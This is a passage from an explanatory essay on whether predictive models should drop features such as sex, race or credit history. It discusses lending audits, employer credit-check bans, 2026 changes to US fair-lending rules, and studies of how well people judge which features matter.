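| Man, 3 years | 87% | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| Woman, 3 years | 94% | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| Man, 5 years | 94% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Woman, 5 years | 97% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

A model that doesn't use sex gives everyone with three years of experience the same estimate, which is close to the men's repayment rate because most of the data comes from men. The lender therefore rejects women with three years of experience but accepts men with five, even though those men repay no more often. The model is still calibrated overall. At three years, it underestimates women's repayment rate by 5.6 points and overestimates men's by 1.4, but these errors cancel because there are four times as many men.

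The harm to women depends on the repayment rates. If men and women with the same experience repaid equally often, hiding sex would do no harm. If women repaid less often, the blind model would favour them.

*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulates three legal regimes using public data from Home Credit, a global consumer lender. Singapore allows lenders to collect an applicant's sex and use it in their models. Canada and the European Union allow lenders to collect it but not to use it in models that decide on individual loans. The United States allows neither.

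Banning the use of sex increased the researchers' measure of discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and lowered profit by about 0.25%. They based the measure on positive predictive value, which here means the share of approved applicants of each sex who repay. The measure is an imperfect guide to unfairness. It rises when the lender misjudges women, as it should, but it isn't zero when the lender judges everyone correctly. Suppose equal numbers of women in the table apply with three and with five years of experience. A lender who knew everyone's true risk would approve both groups of women, who would repay 95.5% of the time on average, and men with five years, who would repay 94% of the time, a gap of 1.5 points. The blind lender approves only people with five years, which doubles the gap to 3 points.

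Kelley and colleagues found that machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical models such as logistic regression. They traced the remaining discrimination to the training procedure, which constructed and selected different features when sex was missing. One possible reason is that a feature useful only in combination with sex looks worthless without it.

They also tested remedies that keep sex out of the final decision. Rebalancing the training data reduced discrimination but had drawbacks. In the table, balancing the sexes raises the estimated repayment rate for applicants with three years of experience to 90.5%. The lender then approves the women it had wrongly rejected, but it also approves men who repay only 87% of the time.

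Another remedy was to guess each applicant's sex from the other features, using a model trained in a country that allows lenders to collect that information. The guesses were up to 91% accurate. Using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

### An audit of 80,000 loans

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined the effects of blindness to race and sex at a large American online lending platform. The platform gave them records of 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, including every feature its risk model used. Software made all decisions about approval and price. The platform had no record of borrowers' race or sex, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

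The audit compared how much profit the lender made on each group. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and expects 6% of borrowers to default and pay nothing, so it charges everyone 14.9% interest. It then earns 9.1% on a group in which 5% default and 6.9% on a group in which 7% default. An unusually profitable group has therefore probably paid too much for its risk. Default rates alone would not show this, because groups with different risks default at different rates even when the lender prices every loan correctly.

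The table shows the annual return on each group's loans, the errors of a risk model that excludes race and sex, and what would change if the model used both.

| Group | Annual return | Blind model's estimate of risk | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3–8.8% | About right | +1 point | Little change |
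| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |

Under the blind model, women paid more than their risk justified and Black borrowers paid less. The model underestimated risk for Black borrowers, just as the breast cancer model without race had done for Black women. In medicine that error can cause a patient to miss a scan, but here it made loans cheaper for Black borrowers.

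The lender did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same features. Adding race and sex raised the model's AUROC only from 0.665 to 0.667 but corrected its calibration for every group.

The lender's actual prices support this account. Among borrowers charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The same pattern could arise if the lender charged some groups more because they were willing to pay more. But given the substitute model's errors, misjudged risk is the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

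Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations for the profit gaps. The first was that the lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest targets, so they should have been more profitable. The second was that those groups might have been better at rejecting bad offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated profits as if every approved applicant had accepted the loan first requested.

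They don't know why the blind model was wrong about these groups. Its features may have missed things like relatives who can lend money in an emergency. If so, race would be a proxy for something a lender could in principle measure, though perhaps not easily.

The audit covers one lender and tests its prices, not whether it unfairly rejected applicants. Errors in guessing race may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. The comparison added race and sex together, so it does not show what would happen if a lender used only sex, which might help women without raising prices for Black borrowers as a group.

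### Bans on employers' credit checks

Lenders hide which group an applicant belongs to and keep the facts about the individual. A ban on credit checks in hiring instead hides a fact about the individual, while the employer can usually still see the applicant's race and sex at an interview.

In a 2012 industry survey, 47% of American employers said they used credit information to screen applicants. The campaign group Demos called the checks an illegitimate barrier to employment and pointed out that credit reports were not designed for hiring. Washington State passed the first ban in 2007, and ten states had one by early 2016. Supporters expected the bans to help Black applicants, whose credit scores are lower on average.

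Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that the bans instead lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised the rate of involuntary job loss among Black new hires by 4 points. An abstract of an earlier version, in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, describes the design. Bans began at different times in different states and did not cover every job, so the researchers could compare workers across places, dates and kinds of job. They used state unemployment insurance records and a national survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. A national recession could not easily produce the same pattern, because it would also affect workers whom no ban covered.

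They attribute this to other screening tools, such as interviews, being less precise for Black job-seekers. They estimate that the errors in these tools have a standard deviation about 60% larger than for white job-seekers, so removing credit reports leaves employers knowing less about Black applicants in particular.

Suppose quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both white and Black job applicants. An interview measures quality with an error whose standard deviation is 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants. A credit report adds a separate measurement, whose error has a standard deviation of 1 for everyone. The employer allows for these errors and hires anyone with an estimated quality of at least 1.

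| Applicants hired | Interview and credit report | Interview only |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Black | 9.5% | 3.0% |

The ban lowers the share of Black applicants hired by more than twice as many percentage points as the share of white applicants hired, although the two groups are equally good. When information is less reliable, the employer's estimates stay closer to the average, so fewer people clear a high bar. The ban has the opposite effect for a job that accepts nearly everyone. If the bar were −1, the ban would raise the share of Black applicants hired from 90.5% to 97.0%.

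Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, studied neighbourhoods instead of individuals. They combined average credit scores from a 5% sample of Americans with credit records with counts of jobs by where workers lived and worked. This let them compare low-score and high-score neighbourhoods before and after a ban. They could also compare jobs that residents of the same neighbourhood held in different places in the same year, so a purely local slump would not distort the result.

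Employment rose by about 1.9% to 3.3% in neighbourhoods with an average score below 620. The gains were largest in government and in better-paid work. Employment in finance, which the bans usually exempted, did not change, which is consistent with the bans having caused the gains elsewhere. But employment fell in neighbourhoods with average scores between 630 and 650.

Clifford and Shoag also found in 74 million online job advertisements that employers in low-score areas began asking more often for a college degree and previous experience, replacing the banned signal with others. In separate survey data, the bans were associated with a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment among prime-age Black adults relative to white adults.

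They illustrate the possible harm with a different model, in which groups differ in average quality but credit reports are equally precise for everyone. Suppose one group has an average quality of 55 and the other 45. An employer estimates each applicant's quality by giving equal weight to the group average and the credit report, and hires anyone with an expected quality of at least 50. An applicant from the second group with a report of 60 has an expected quality of 52.5 and gets the job. Without the report, the employer uses the group average of 45 and rejects the same person. So members of a group with worse credit on average can be hurt by a ban if their own credit is good.

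Both models assume that employers judge applicants partly by race when they lack better information, which employment law forbids. If employers do this, part of the harm comes from their response to the information ban, and stronger enforcement of employment law could reduce it. Degree requirements, by contrast, can exclude more Black applicants even if the employer ignores race.

Both studies find that the bans made outcomes relatively worse for Black workers and that employers turned to other signals, but they differ on who gained or lost and why. Clifford and Shoag find that residents of the lowest-score neighbourhoods gained, and their explanation emphasises new job requirements, while Bartik and Nelson emphasise the unreliability of interviews. These findings can all be true, since many Black job-seekers do not live in the lowest-score neighbourhoods, and some residents of those neighbourhoods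 have good credit.

In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) studied the group most likely to benefit, unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses. Bans raised the rate at which they found jobs by about 28%, and their new jobs lasted longer. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that bad credit is a strong sign of a bad worker, whereas the extra job losses in Bartik and Nelson suggest that employers lost useful information. Neither study measures job performance directly, so how much credit reports reveal about it remains uncertain.

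Employers may also have created fewer jobs. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* found that vacancies fell by 5.5% in occupations covered by the bans, relative to exempt ones. Some of that difference could come from vacancies moving to exempt occupations instead of disappearing.

Employers who see credit reports may use them unfairly. In *Disparate Impact?*, an experiment with 1,050 hiring professionals, a bad credit report reduced women's chances of being hired more than men's, and reduced salary offers to Black applicants more than to white applicants. A ban on the reports would stop this, but the experiment does not show how the same professionals would judge the applicants if nobody were allowed to see a report.

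Clifford and Shoag cite earlier research in which withholding information did help. Orchestras hired more women when they hid the sex of musicians, and a ban on using age raised employment among older workers. In both cases employers could still judge each person without knowing which group they belonged to. An orchestra can hear how well a musician plays from behind a screen, so it loses little or no information about the target.

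### Reasons to withhold information anyway

A lender or legislator can accept the evidence that blindness reduces accuracy and still favour it. One reason is dignity, since people object to being treated as samples of a group they did not choose to join. US lending rules already reflect something like this objection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders to use statistics about how likely any category of people is to have children. Lenders who consider income from part-time work or alimony must assess its reliability from the applicant's own circumstances, not from group averages.

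All statistical lending judges people by what similar people did. A man with three years of work experience may also resent being judged by how others with the same experience repaid their loans. Anyone making this argument therefore needs a reason to treat sex or race differently from work experience. One is that applicants can't change them, and another is that people have long used them to exclude and degrade others. Neither reason depends on whether the feature predicts repayment. But a woman who pays more because the model leaves out her sex might reasonably doubt that the rule protects her dignity.

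A second reason is that a simple ban makes intentional discrimination harder to disguise. An inspector can check whether a model contains a column for race. If lenders could use race whenever it improved prediction, a prejudiced lender could choose data and models that seemed to justify the result, and the inspector would have to settle a statistical dispute. This argument was strongest when loan officers used their own discretion in each case. It is weaker for automated lending, where an auditor can rerun the model and compare its estimates with repayments.

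Lenders go further than the prohibition requires. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. One vendor said that most firms first ask whether each feature is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". A regulator described red, yellow and green lists of features, with those on the red list barred from models. Such lists can catch proxies for race, but they can also exclude a sound feature merely because nobody can explain it.

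Deterrence is a better argument against using protected characteristics than against recording them. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Amazon removed names and sex from the data for a hiring model, but the model still discriminated against women because it had learned from a mostly male workforce. Amazon discovered the problem before using the model on real applicants because it had kept data on sex for checking. Kelley and colleagues argue that lenders should at least be able to keep such data to check their own models.

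The third reason is that accurate predictions can perpetuate past injustice. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, notes that the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. A family that lenders once shut out of home ownership has less wealth for a crisis, so it may be more likely to default. A lender who used race to predict that risk accurately would charge the family more because of the earlier exclusion.

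Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In *Employer Credit Checks*, Corbae and Glover (2024) model a poverty trap in which people with poor credit struggle to find work and cannot repair their credit without a job. Credit checks help employers identify productive workers in this model, but the case for a ban is that they can also keep people poor.

Blindness to characteristics such as race is a crude remedy for past injustice, however. Income, savings and credit history still reflect that injustice after a lender removes race. In the audit, blindness happened to lower prices for Black borrowers, but nobody had chosen the size of that benefit, and the same policy raised prices for women. A lender that openly offers better terms to a disadvantaged group can choose whom to help and by how much, but it must consider the characteristic that blindness hides.

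### US lending law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B puts it into effect. Lenders may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions. Lawyers call a breach of this rule disparate treatment. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, however, provided that applicants aged 62 or over do not lose points for their age.

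Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. From 1977, Regulation B treated such a practice as potentially unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule, effective July 21, that removed this test and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. A lender that uses a neutral feature now violates Regulation B only if the feature is a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of helping or harming a protected group.

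Women overcharged by a model that doesn't use sex therefore have less protection than before. Under the old test, a lender at least had a legal reason to look for other features that would reduce the error. Now, in the CFPB's view, leaving the error in place breaks no federal lending rule unless the lender intended to discriminate. Adding sex to the model to correct the error is disparate treatment. Guessing applicants' sex to assess women more accurately, as Kelley and colleagues proposed, would probably count as using an intentional proxy.

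The CFPB says it is bringing the regulation into line with the wording of the Act. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already recognised disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. The CFPB can change its regulation but not the Act, so judges may still disagree with its reading.

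The same rule restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, so they lose their most direct way to address past exclusion.

Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. Some state laws also cover other loans. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry reported in August (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith,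 *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, D.C., and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the other in Massachusetts on October 29. If the plaintiffs win, the old test for disparate impact could return, but lenders still could not use sex or race to correct a model. They would have to find other features that explain why women repay more often than the blind model predicts.

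## How well people judge which features matter

Lenders who reject features that seem unrelated to creditworthiness assume they can tell by intuition which features predict repayment. Researchers have tested such judgments by asking people which features matter, then checking how models perform when built according to the answers.

### Experts, laypeople and 13,000 variables

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows nearly 5,000 children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used nearly 13,000 variables collected up to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15.

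In *Humans in the Loop*, Filippova, Gilroy and colleagues (2019) asked people which variables to use. Of the 786 researchers they contacted who had published work based on the study, 104 took part, as did about 700 laypeople recruited online. Participants saw two possible predictors at a time, such as household income and school quality, and chose the better one for a given outcome. They could also add predictors for others to vote on. This produced 68 concepts, which Filippova and colleagues matched by hand to 271 variables.

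They used these judgments in two ways. One was to drop every variable that was not on the list. The other was to keep all the variables but make it easier for the model to use the highly rated ones. The model was a regression with a penalty on large weights:

penalty = λ Σ s_j [α|β_j| + (1 − α)β_j²/2].

Here β_j is the weight on variable j, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The factor s_j equals 1 minus the variable's score divided by 100. A variable that won all its comparisons scored 100 and was not penalized, while one that won none received the full penalty.

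The table shows mean squared error for families held out of training, so lower is better. The last column uses about 600 summary variables that the study's staff built for other researchers.

| Outcome | Always predict the average | All variables | All, weighted by expert ratings | Listed variables only | Staff variables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | 0.425 | 0.3554 | 0.3543 | 0.3639 | 0.3780 |
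| Grit (perseverance) | 0.253 | 0.2447 | 0.2478 | 0.2506 | 0.2494 |
| Material hardship | 0.025 | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 0.0227 | 0.0228 |
| Eviction | 0.056 | 0.0545 | 0.0545 | 0.0549 | 0.0555 |
| Caregiver laid off | 0.167 | 0.1656 | 0.1638 | 0.1646 | 0.1626 |
| Caregiver in job training | 0.185 | 0.1780 | 0.1781 | 0.1851 | 0.1820 |

Both ways of dropping variables raised the error for five of the six outcomes. For material hardship, the full set of variables cut the error by about a fifth compared with predicting the average, but the listed variables cut it by only about a tenth. The 68 concepts did not include earlier hardship, such as bills the family had failed to pay, which may explain much of that loss.

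The participants may have judged the concepts they saw quite well. The shortened list included every concept, even those with low ratings, so the loss came from variables that nobody had listed or that the researchers had not matched to a concept. For example, the researchers matched "teacher quality" to a single variable.

Weighting by the ratings made little difference. Across comparable approaches, the average reduction in error was 5.39% without ratings, 5.29% with expert ratings and 5.25% with lay ratings. Unlike deleting a variable, giving it a low rating still lets a model use it if the data support it strongly enough.

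Layoffs were the exception. The staff variables gave the best predictions of any approach, and expert ratings also helped. Filippova and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge may be useful for some outcomes. But only four experts voted on layoffs, casting 32 votes, and laypeople's ratings lowered the error almost as much. Every approach's error on layoffs was also close to the error from predicting the average, so the differences between approaches could easily be chance.

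### Accepting an odd word without understanding it

Words in product reviews should be easier to judge than the causes of a layoff. Qu and colleagues tested 300 people on words like "problems", which predicts a good review. They chose words whose effect was counterintuitive or that intuition didn't make clear, and checked that a review classifier did significantly worse without each one. Participants said whether a word pointed to a good or a bad review, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether the classifier should treat it as strong evidence.

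Without help, participants chose the right direction half the time. In half of those cases, they also judged that the classifier should rely on the word, so they answered both questions correctly 25% of the time, no better than random guessing. The words were deliberately puzzling, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary words, but these are the words a developer would be tempted to remove.

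Other participants received help. Some saw a pie chart of how many good and bad reviews contained the word. Some saw 25 good and 25 bad reviews, and others saw common phrases from each group, such as "installs in minutes" and "broke within minutes". The table shows which tools gave a statistically significant improvement over no help.

| Help given | Right direction | Also accepted as strong evidence | Plausible situations listed |
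|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common phrases | Yes | No (narrowly) | Yes |
| Sample reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart led people to accept a word but did not help them explain it. People who saw only the pie chart rated the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people without help did. Adding phrases or sample reviews to the chart raised all three ratings. No tool made participants more confident in their answers.

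The main experiment doesn't show whether people judged features accurately or simply accepted them, because every word in it was a sound predictor and a tool that made people accept anything would have achieved a perfect score. A pie chart would be just as persuasive for a shortcut, such as the ruler beside suspicious moles in a clinic's photographs. Qu and colleagues warn that figures alone may lead people to accept a model's reasoning superficially.

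The situations participants listed don't prove understanding either. A situation counted as valid if it concerned product reviews, included the word and fitted the direction the participant had chosen. "Minutes" predicts praise for car products, where it often describes quick installation, and complaints about pet products, which may break within minutes. A participant who chose the wrong direction for either category could still list a valid situation. Qu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues in which people invented reasons why randomly highlighted words were predictive.

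Qu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace human judges. They used BART, an older language model, to estimate how likely each of 600 words was to convey praise. The correlation between BART's estimates and the answers of five people per word was 0.91. They chose words across the whole range of BART's estimates, which probably made the correlation higher than it would be for words picked at random.

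However, BART was imitating human intuition, not measuring how well words predict. It had assigned many of the puzzling words to the wrong kind of review with high confidence. A model like this can help a developer find features that people are likely to wrongly reject, but using it to decide which features to remove would repeat their mistakes.

### Signals that nobody thought to look for

People can also fail to notice a feature that should be removed. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of image models revealed shortcuts planted in the training images. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, added only to images of one class.

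To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, the researchers added that shortcut to images the model had assigned to other classes. The model counted as spurious if more than 85% of its answers switched to the shortcut's class. To count as normal, a model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced an answer. Concept activation measures how much the model depends on a concept the user names. Training point ranking lists the training images that most affected an answer.

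All three methods could give evidence of the tag or stripes if the user already suspected them and knew what to inspect. The user had to make heat maps from images containing the shortcut, and concept activation worked only if the user named the shortcut. Neither method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

Heat maps also gave false positives. When the researchers put a tag on an image and gave it to a normal model, the map often highlighted the tag, although the model did not rely on it. A developer could therefore remove a feature to fix a problem the model did not have.

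To simulate a user who doesn't know about the shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of spurious and normal models on images without it. When the shortcut was a tag, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four heat-map methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ, yet they conclude that the maps would not alert a user. A stronger reason for that conclusion is that a user would usually have no normal model for comparison, and a different map would not necessarily point to a tag that isn't in the image.

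In a more direct experiment, they asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
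|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and a concept activation explanation gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. People without an explanation rated it 4 even after a warning.

Heat maps and concept activation did make people more doubtful of the spurious model, but not enough to reject it. With either explanation, its median rating was one point lower than the normal model's, whether or not people had been warned. With training point ranking, the median was the same for both models, so there was no sign that it helped people tell them apart.

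### Words that people marked as relevant

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for human judgment. In one set of film reviews, people had reversed each review's verdict by changing only what was necessary. In another, they had highlighted the words that showed the verdict. In a third set, they had marked words in pairs of sentences, where the task was to tell entailment from contradiction.

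Kaushik and colleagues replaced either the marked or the unmarked words in the training texts with random words, then trained new models. They tested the models on ordinary texts from the same source and from elsewhere. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced all the marked words or all the unmarked words. For film reviews, the texts from elsewhere came from Yelp.

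| Training texts and model | Marked words replaced, same source | Marked words replaced, new source | Unmarked words replaced, same source | Unmarked words replaced, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reviews, support vector machine | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Edited reviews, BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Highlighted reviews, support vector machine | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
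| Highlighted reviews, Longformer | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | −19.7 | −21.3 to −31.5 | −6.2 | −2.3 to −5.5 |

Replacing the unmarked words improved accuracy on new sources in only two of the five rows, and lowered accuracy on the original source in all five, by 6 to 17 points. Some of that loss may not reflect lost signal, because most words in a review are unmarked and replacing them all leaves a text that is mostly nonsense.

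Comparing sources within each row is more informative, because the disruption to the training texts is the same. Losing the marked words always hurt performance more on new sources than on the original one, while losing the unmarked words always hurt it less. The words people marked therefore had a link to the label that carried over better to new sources. This pattern did not hold when the researchers used a model's own measures of which words mattered.

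They explain the pattern with a simple causal model. A hidden factor affects two features, x1 and x2, but only x1 affects the target. If x1 is measured exactly, regression gives x2 no weight. Suppose every effect and variance equals 1, and x1 now has measurement noise of variance v. The weights become

x1: 3/(3 + 2v)

x2: v/(3 + 2v).

With v = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. Replacing marked words with random ones is like adding noise to x1, so the model relies more on words such as "horror" and "romance", which reveal a film's genre. Relying on these words improves predictions as long as genre stays linked to the verdict, which may not be true in restaurant reviews. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that real text is much more complicated than this model, and that genre might still help with a related product such as audiobooks.

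Human judgment also improved models without deleting anything. Kaushik and colleagues trained four kinds of model on original film reviews and versions that people had edited to reverse the verdict. The editors left "horror" in place when they reversed a horror film's review, so the word appeared with both verdicts. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, adding the reversed reviews raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.2 points in all 12 tests on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. None of the four automatic methods for reversing reviews did as well.

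### "Unfair" and "irrelevant" are different verdicts

Kaushik and colleagues connect relevance with fairness, noting that under one view of fair procedure, decisions should rest on a person's qualifications rather than on distant proxies. They suggest that a real qualification might be one that causes the outcome. But a cause can be unfair to use. Having a parent in prison might make a child more likely to be arrested as an adult, for example through poverty, but it would be odd to call this a qualification for a longer sentence.

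Surveys need to ask about fairness and relevance separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40% of defendants had a parent in prison, and 50% of those defendants are arrested again, compared with 30% of the others. A court that ignores the parent's imprisonment would give everyone a 38% risk, which would raise the mean squared error of its predictions from 0.226 to 0.236, about 4%.

Someone who calls the feature irrelevant is wrong about these data, but someone who calls it unfair may accept every figure and still think that defendants should not suffer for what their parents did. If survey researchers ask only whether a court should use the feature, both people will answer no. A developer who reads those answers as evidence about prediction will expect that removing the feature won't reduce predictive accuracy.

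The wording of a question affects what people's judgments can show. Filippova and colleagues asked which variable was the better predictor, so their results bear directly on predictive relevance. In the study by Qu and colleagues, the question was whether a classifier should treat a word as strong evidence, and a participant could answer no because the word seemed an improper basis for judging a review.

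### When human verdicts did well and badly

People did best when the label depended largely on how readers understand a text, such as whether a review is favourable. Someone who marks "awful" as relevant is using much the same knowledge that produced the label. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which nine-year-olds' families will face eviction by the time the children are 15. For outcomes like this, published researchers' ratings were not clearly better than laypeople's.

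Context helped people judge words even when they knew the subject. The people who edited reviews saw each word in a complete text. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only a puzzling word did no better than chance, while those who also saw common phrases chose the right direction more often. A list of influential words or variables lacks that context, so it is a poor basis for deciding what to delete.

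People also did better when told what to look for, as with the warned users of concept activation. The human judge in SHIFT had the same advantage, because they knew that the classifier was supposed to predict profession. Neither result shows that people can find a harmful signal that nobody has suggested to them.

Using human ratings to delete variables did considerable harm in the Fragile Families Challenge, while using them as weights did little. But the held-out families came from the same study as the training families, so the experiment could not show whether the chosen variables would have held up better elsewhere. The film reviews and sentence pairs suggest that they might have, since unmarked words always mattered less on new sources. So when a person rejects a feature, that is weak evidence that the feature carries no information. It can be better evidence that the feature's link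 to the label won't last, at least when the person understands how the label arises.

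## Tests to run before removing a feature

Someone's judgment that a feature is irrelevant is a reason to test it, but removing it should depend on evidence about the data, the model and the decision. The six tests below begin with those that need only data and end with one whose result can override all the others.

The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death shows why one or two tests are not enough. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits records from a 1990s project that aimed to decide which patients to admit to hospital. In that project, a program that learned simple rules exposed the asthma pattern. The project team then chose logistic regression over neural networks for use on patients, although the networks had the higher AUROC on one data set (0.86 against 0.77). The team knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but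 they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as a lower risk for pregnant women.

### 1. Does it add information once the core features are known?

Comparing cases that are alike on the core features shows whether a puzzling feature adds information. Suppose site A groups its patients by the risk that their core features predict, and half of the patients in one group have the puzzling feature. The outcome occurs in 40% of patients with the feature and 20% of those without it. A model that uses the feature predicts 40% and 20%, with a mean squared error of 0.200. A model that doesn't use it predicts 30% for everyone, with an error of 0.210, so the feature improves the predictions.

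A developer who screens many features will find some differences like this by chance. *UNMASK* splits the data to guard against this. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes candidate patterns as short computer expressions that are true or false of any text. For sentence pairs, 172 distinct patterns passed the initial checks. Testing each against three labels takes 516 comparisons, and about 26 of them would look significant at the 5% level even if no pattern were related to any label.

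The method therefore applies a stricter threshold to 70% of the examples, then retests the patterns that pass on the other 30%. In both parts, the odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. At site A, the ratio is 2.67. This removes most chance patterns, but it tests each pattern alone, without controlling for core features. Both parts also come from the same collection, so the split can't show whether a pattern holds elsewhere.

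A different check asks whether some third factor accounts for the whole association. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that store past experience and consult it later. In simulated household tasks, agents that went to the fridge first succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.62. For numerical variables X and Y and a third factor C, the correlation that remains after allowing for C is

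(r_XY − r_XC · r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²)(1 − r_YC²)).

If going to the fridge first and succeeding each had a correlation of 0.78 with task type, their partial correlation would be (0.62 − 0.608) / 0.392, or 0.03, which is the value the paper reports after controlling for task type. Going to the fridge first therefore adds almost no information about success when the task type is known, though it would still help a predictor without access to the task type.

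A near-zero result does not always justify removal. The feature may improve prediction only in combination with another one, or a duplicate elsewhere in the data may hide its contribution. A positive result can mean that the core risk levels are too broad, and that patients with the feature are sicker within each level. The feature still improves prediction then, but measuring the core features better might make it unnecessary.

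### 2. Does that information persist?

We now apply the model from site A to site B, where half the patients at the same risk level also have the feature. The table shows two versions of site B.

| Site | Outcome with feature | Outcome without it | Error if A's model keeps the feature | Error if it drops the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| B, link holds | 40% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.210 |
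| B, link gone | 30% | 30% | 0.220 | 0.210 |

Nothing at site A distinguishes the two versions. Neither does overall calibration at site B, because 30% of patients have the outcome in both versions and A's model predicts 30% on average. To distinguish them, the developer has to compare patients with and without the feature at the same risk level.

This comparison needs enough patients. A true difference of 20 points is about three times its standard error with 100 patients in each group, but only 1.4 times with 20, so a site that small could easily show a large difference where none exists, or miss a real one. If the link is weaker at site B, say 35% against 25%, the error is the same whether the feature is kept or dropped. If the model can be refitted at site B, keeping the feature would still reduce the error.

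When a feature's link to the outcome is tested at several sites, the sites should differ in whatever might have produced the link. X-rays from a second hospital are a poor test of whether scanner marks predict disease if both hospitals use the same scanner. The same comparison can be made across years, or between men and women, and a link that holds for only one group can be used for that group alone. But asthma would probably predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia in any hospital that treats asthma patients aggressively, so a link that holds under current practice might not hold if practice changed.

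### 3. Does changing only this feature change the outcome, or just the prediction?

Moonlight can help predict tides, even though dimming it would not change them. A feature that doesn't affect the outcome can therefore be worth keeping if people only want a forecast. Testing whether a feature affects the outcome matters more when someone may change the feature, or act on the prediction as if the feature were a cause.

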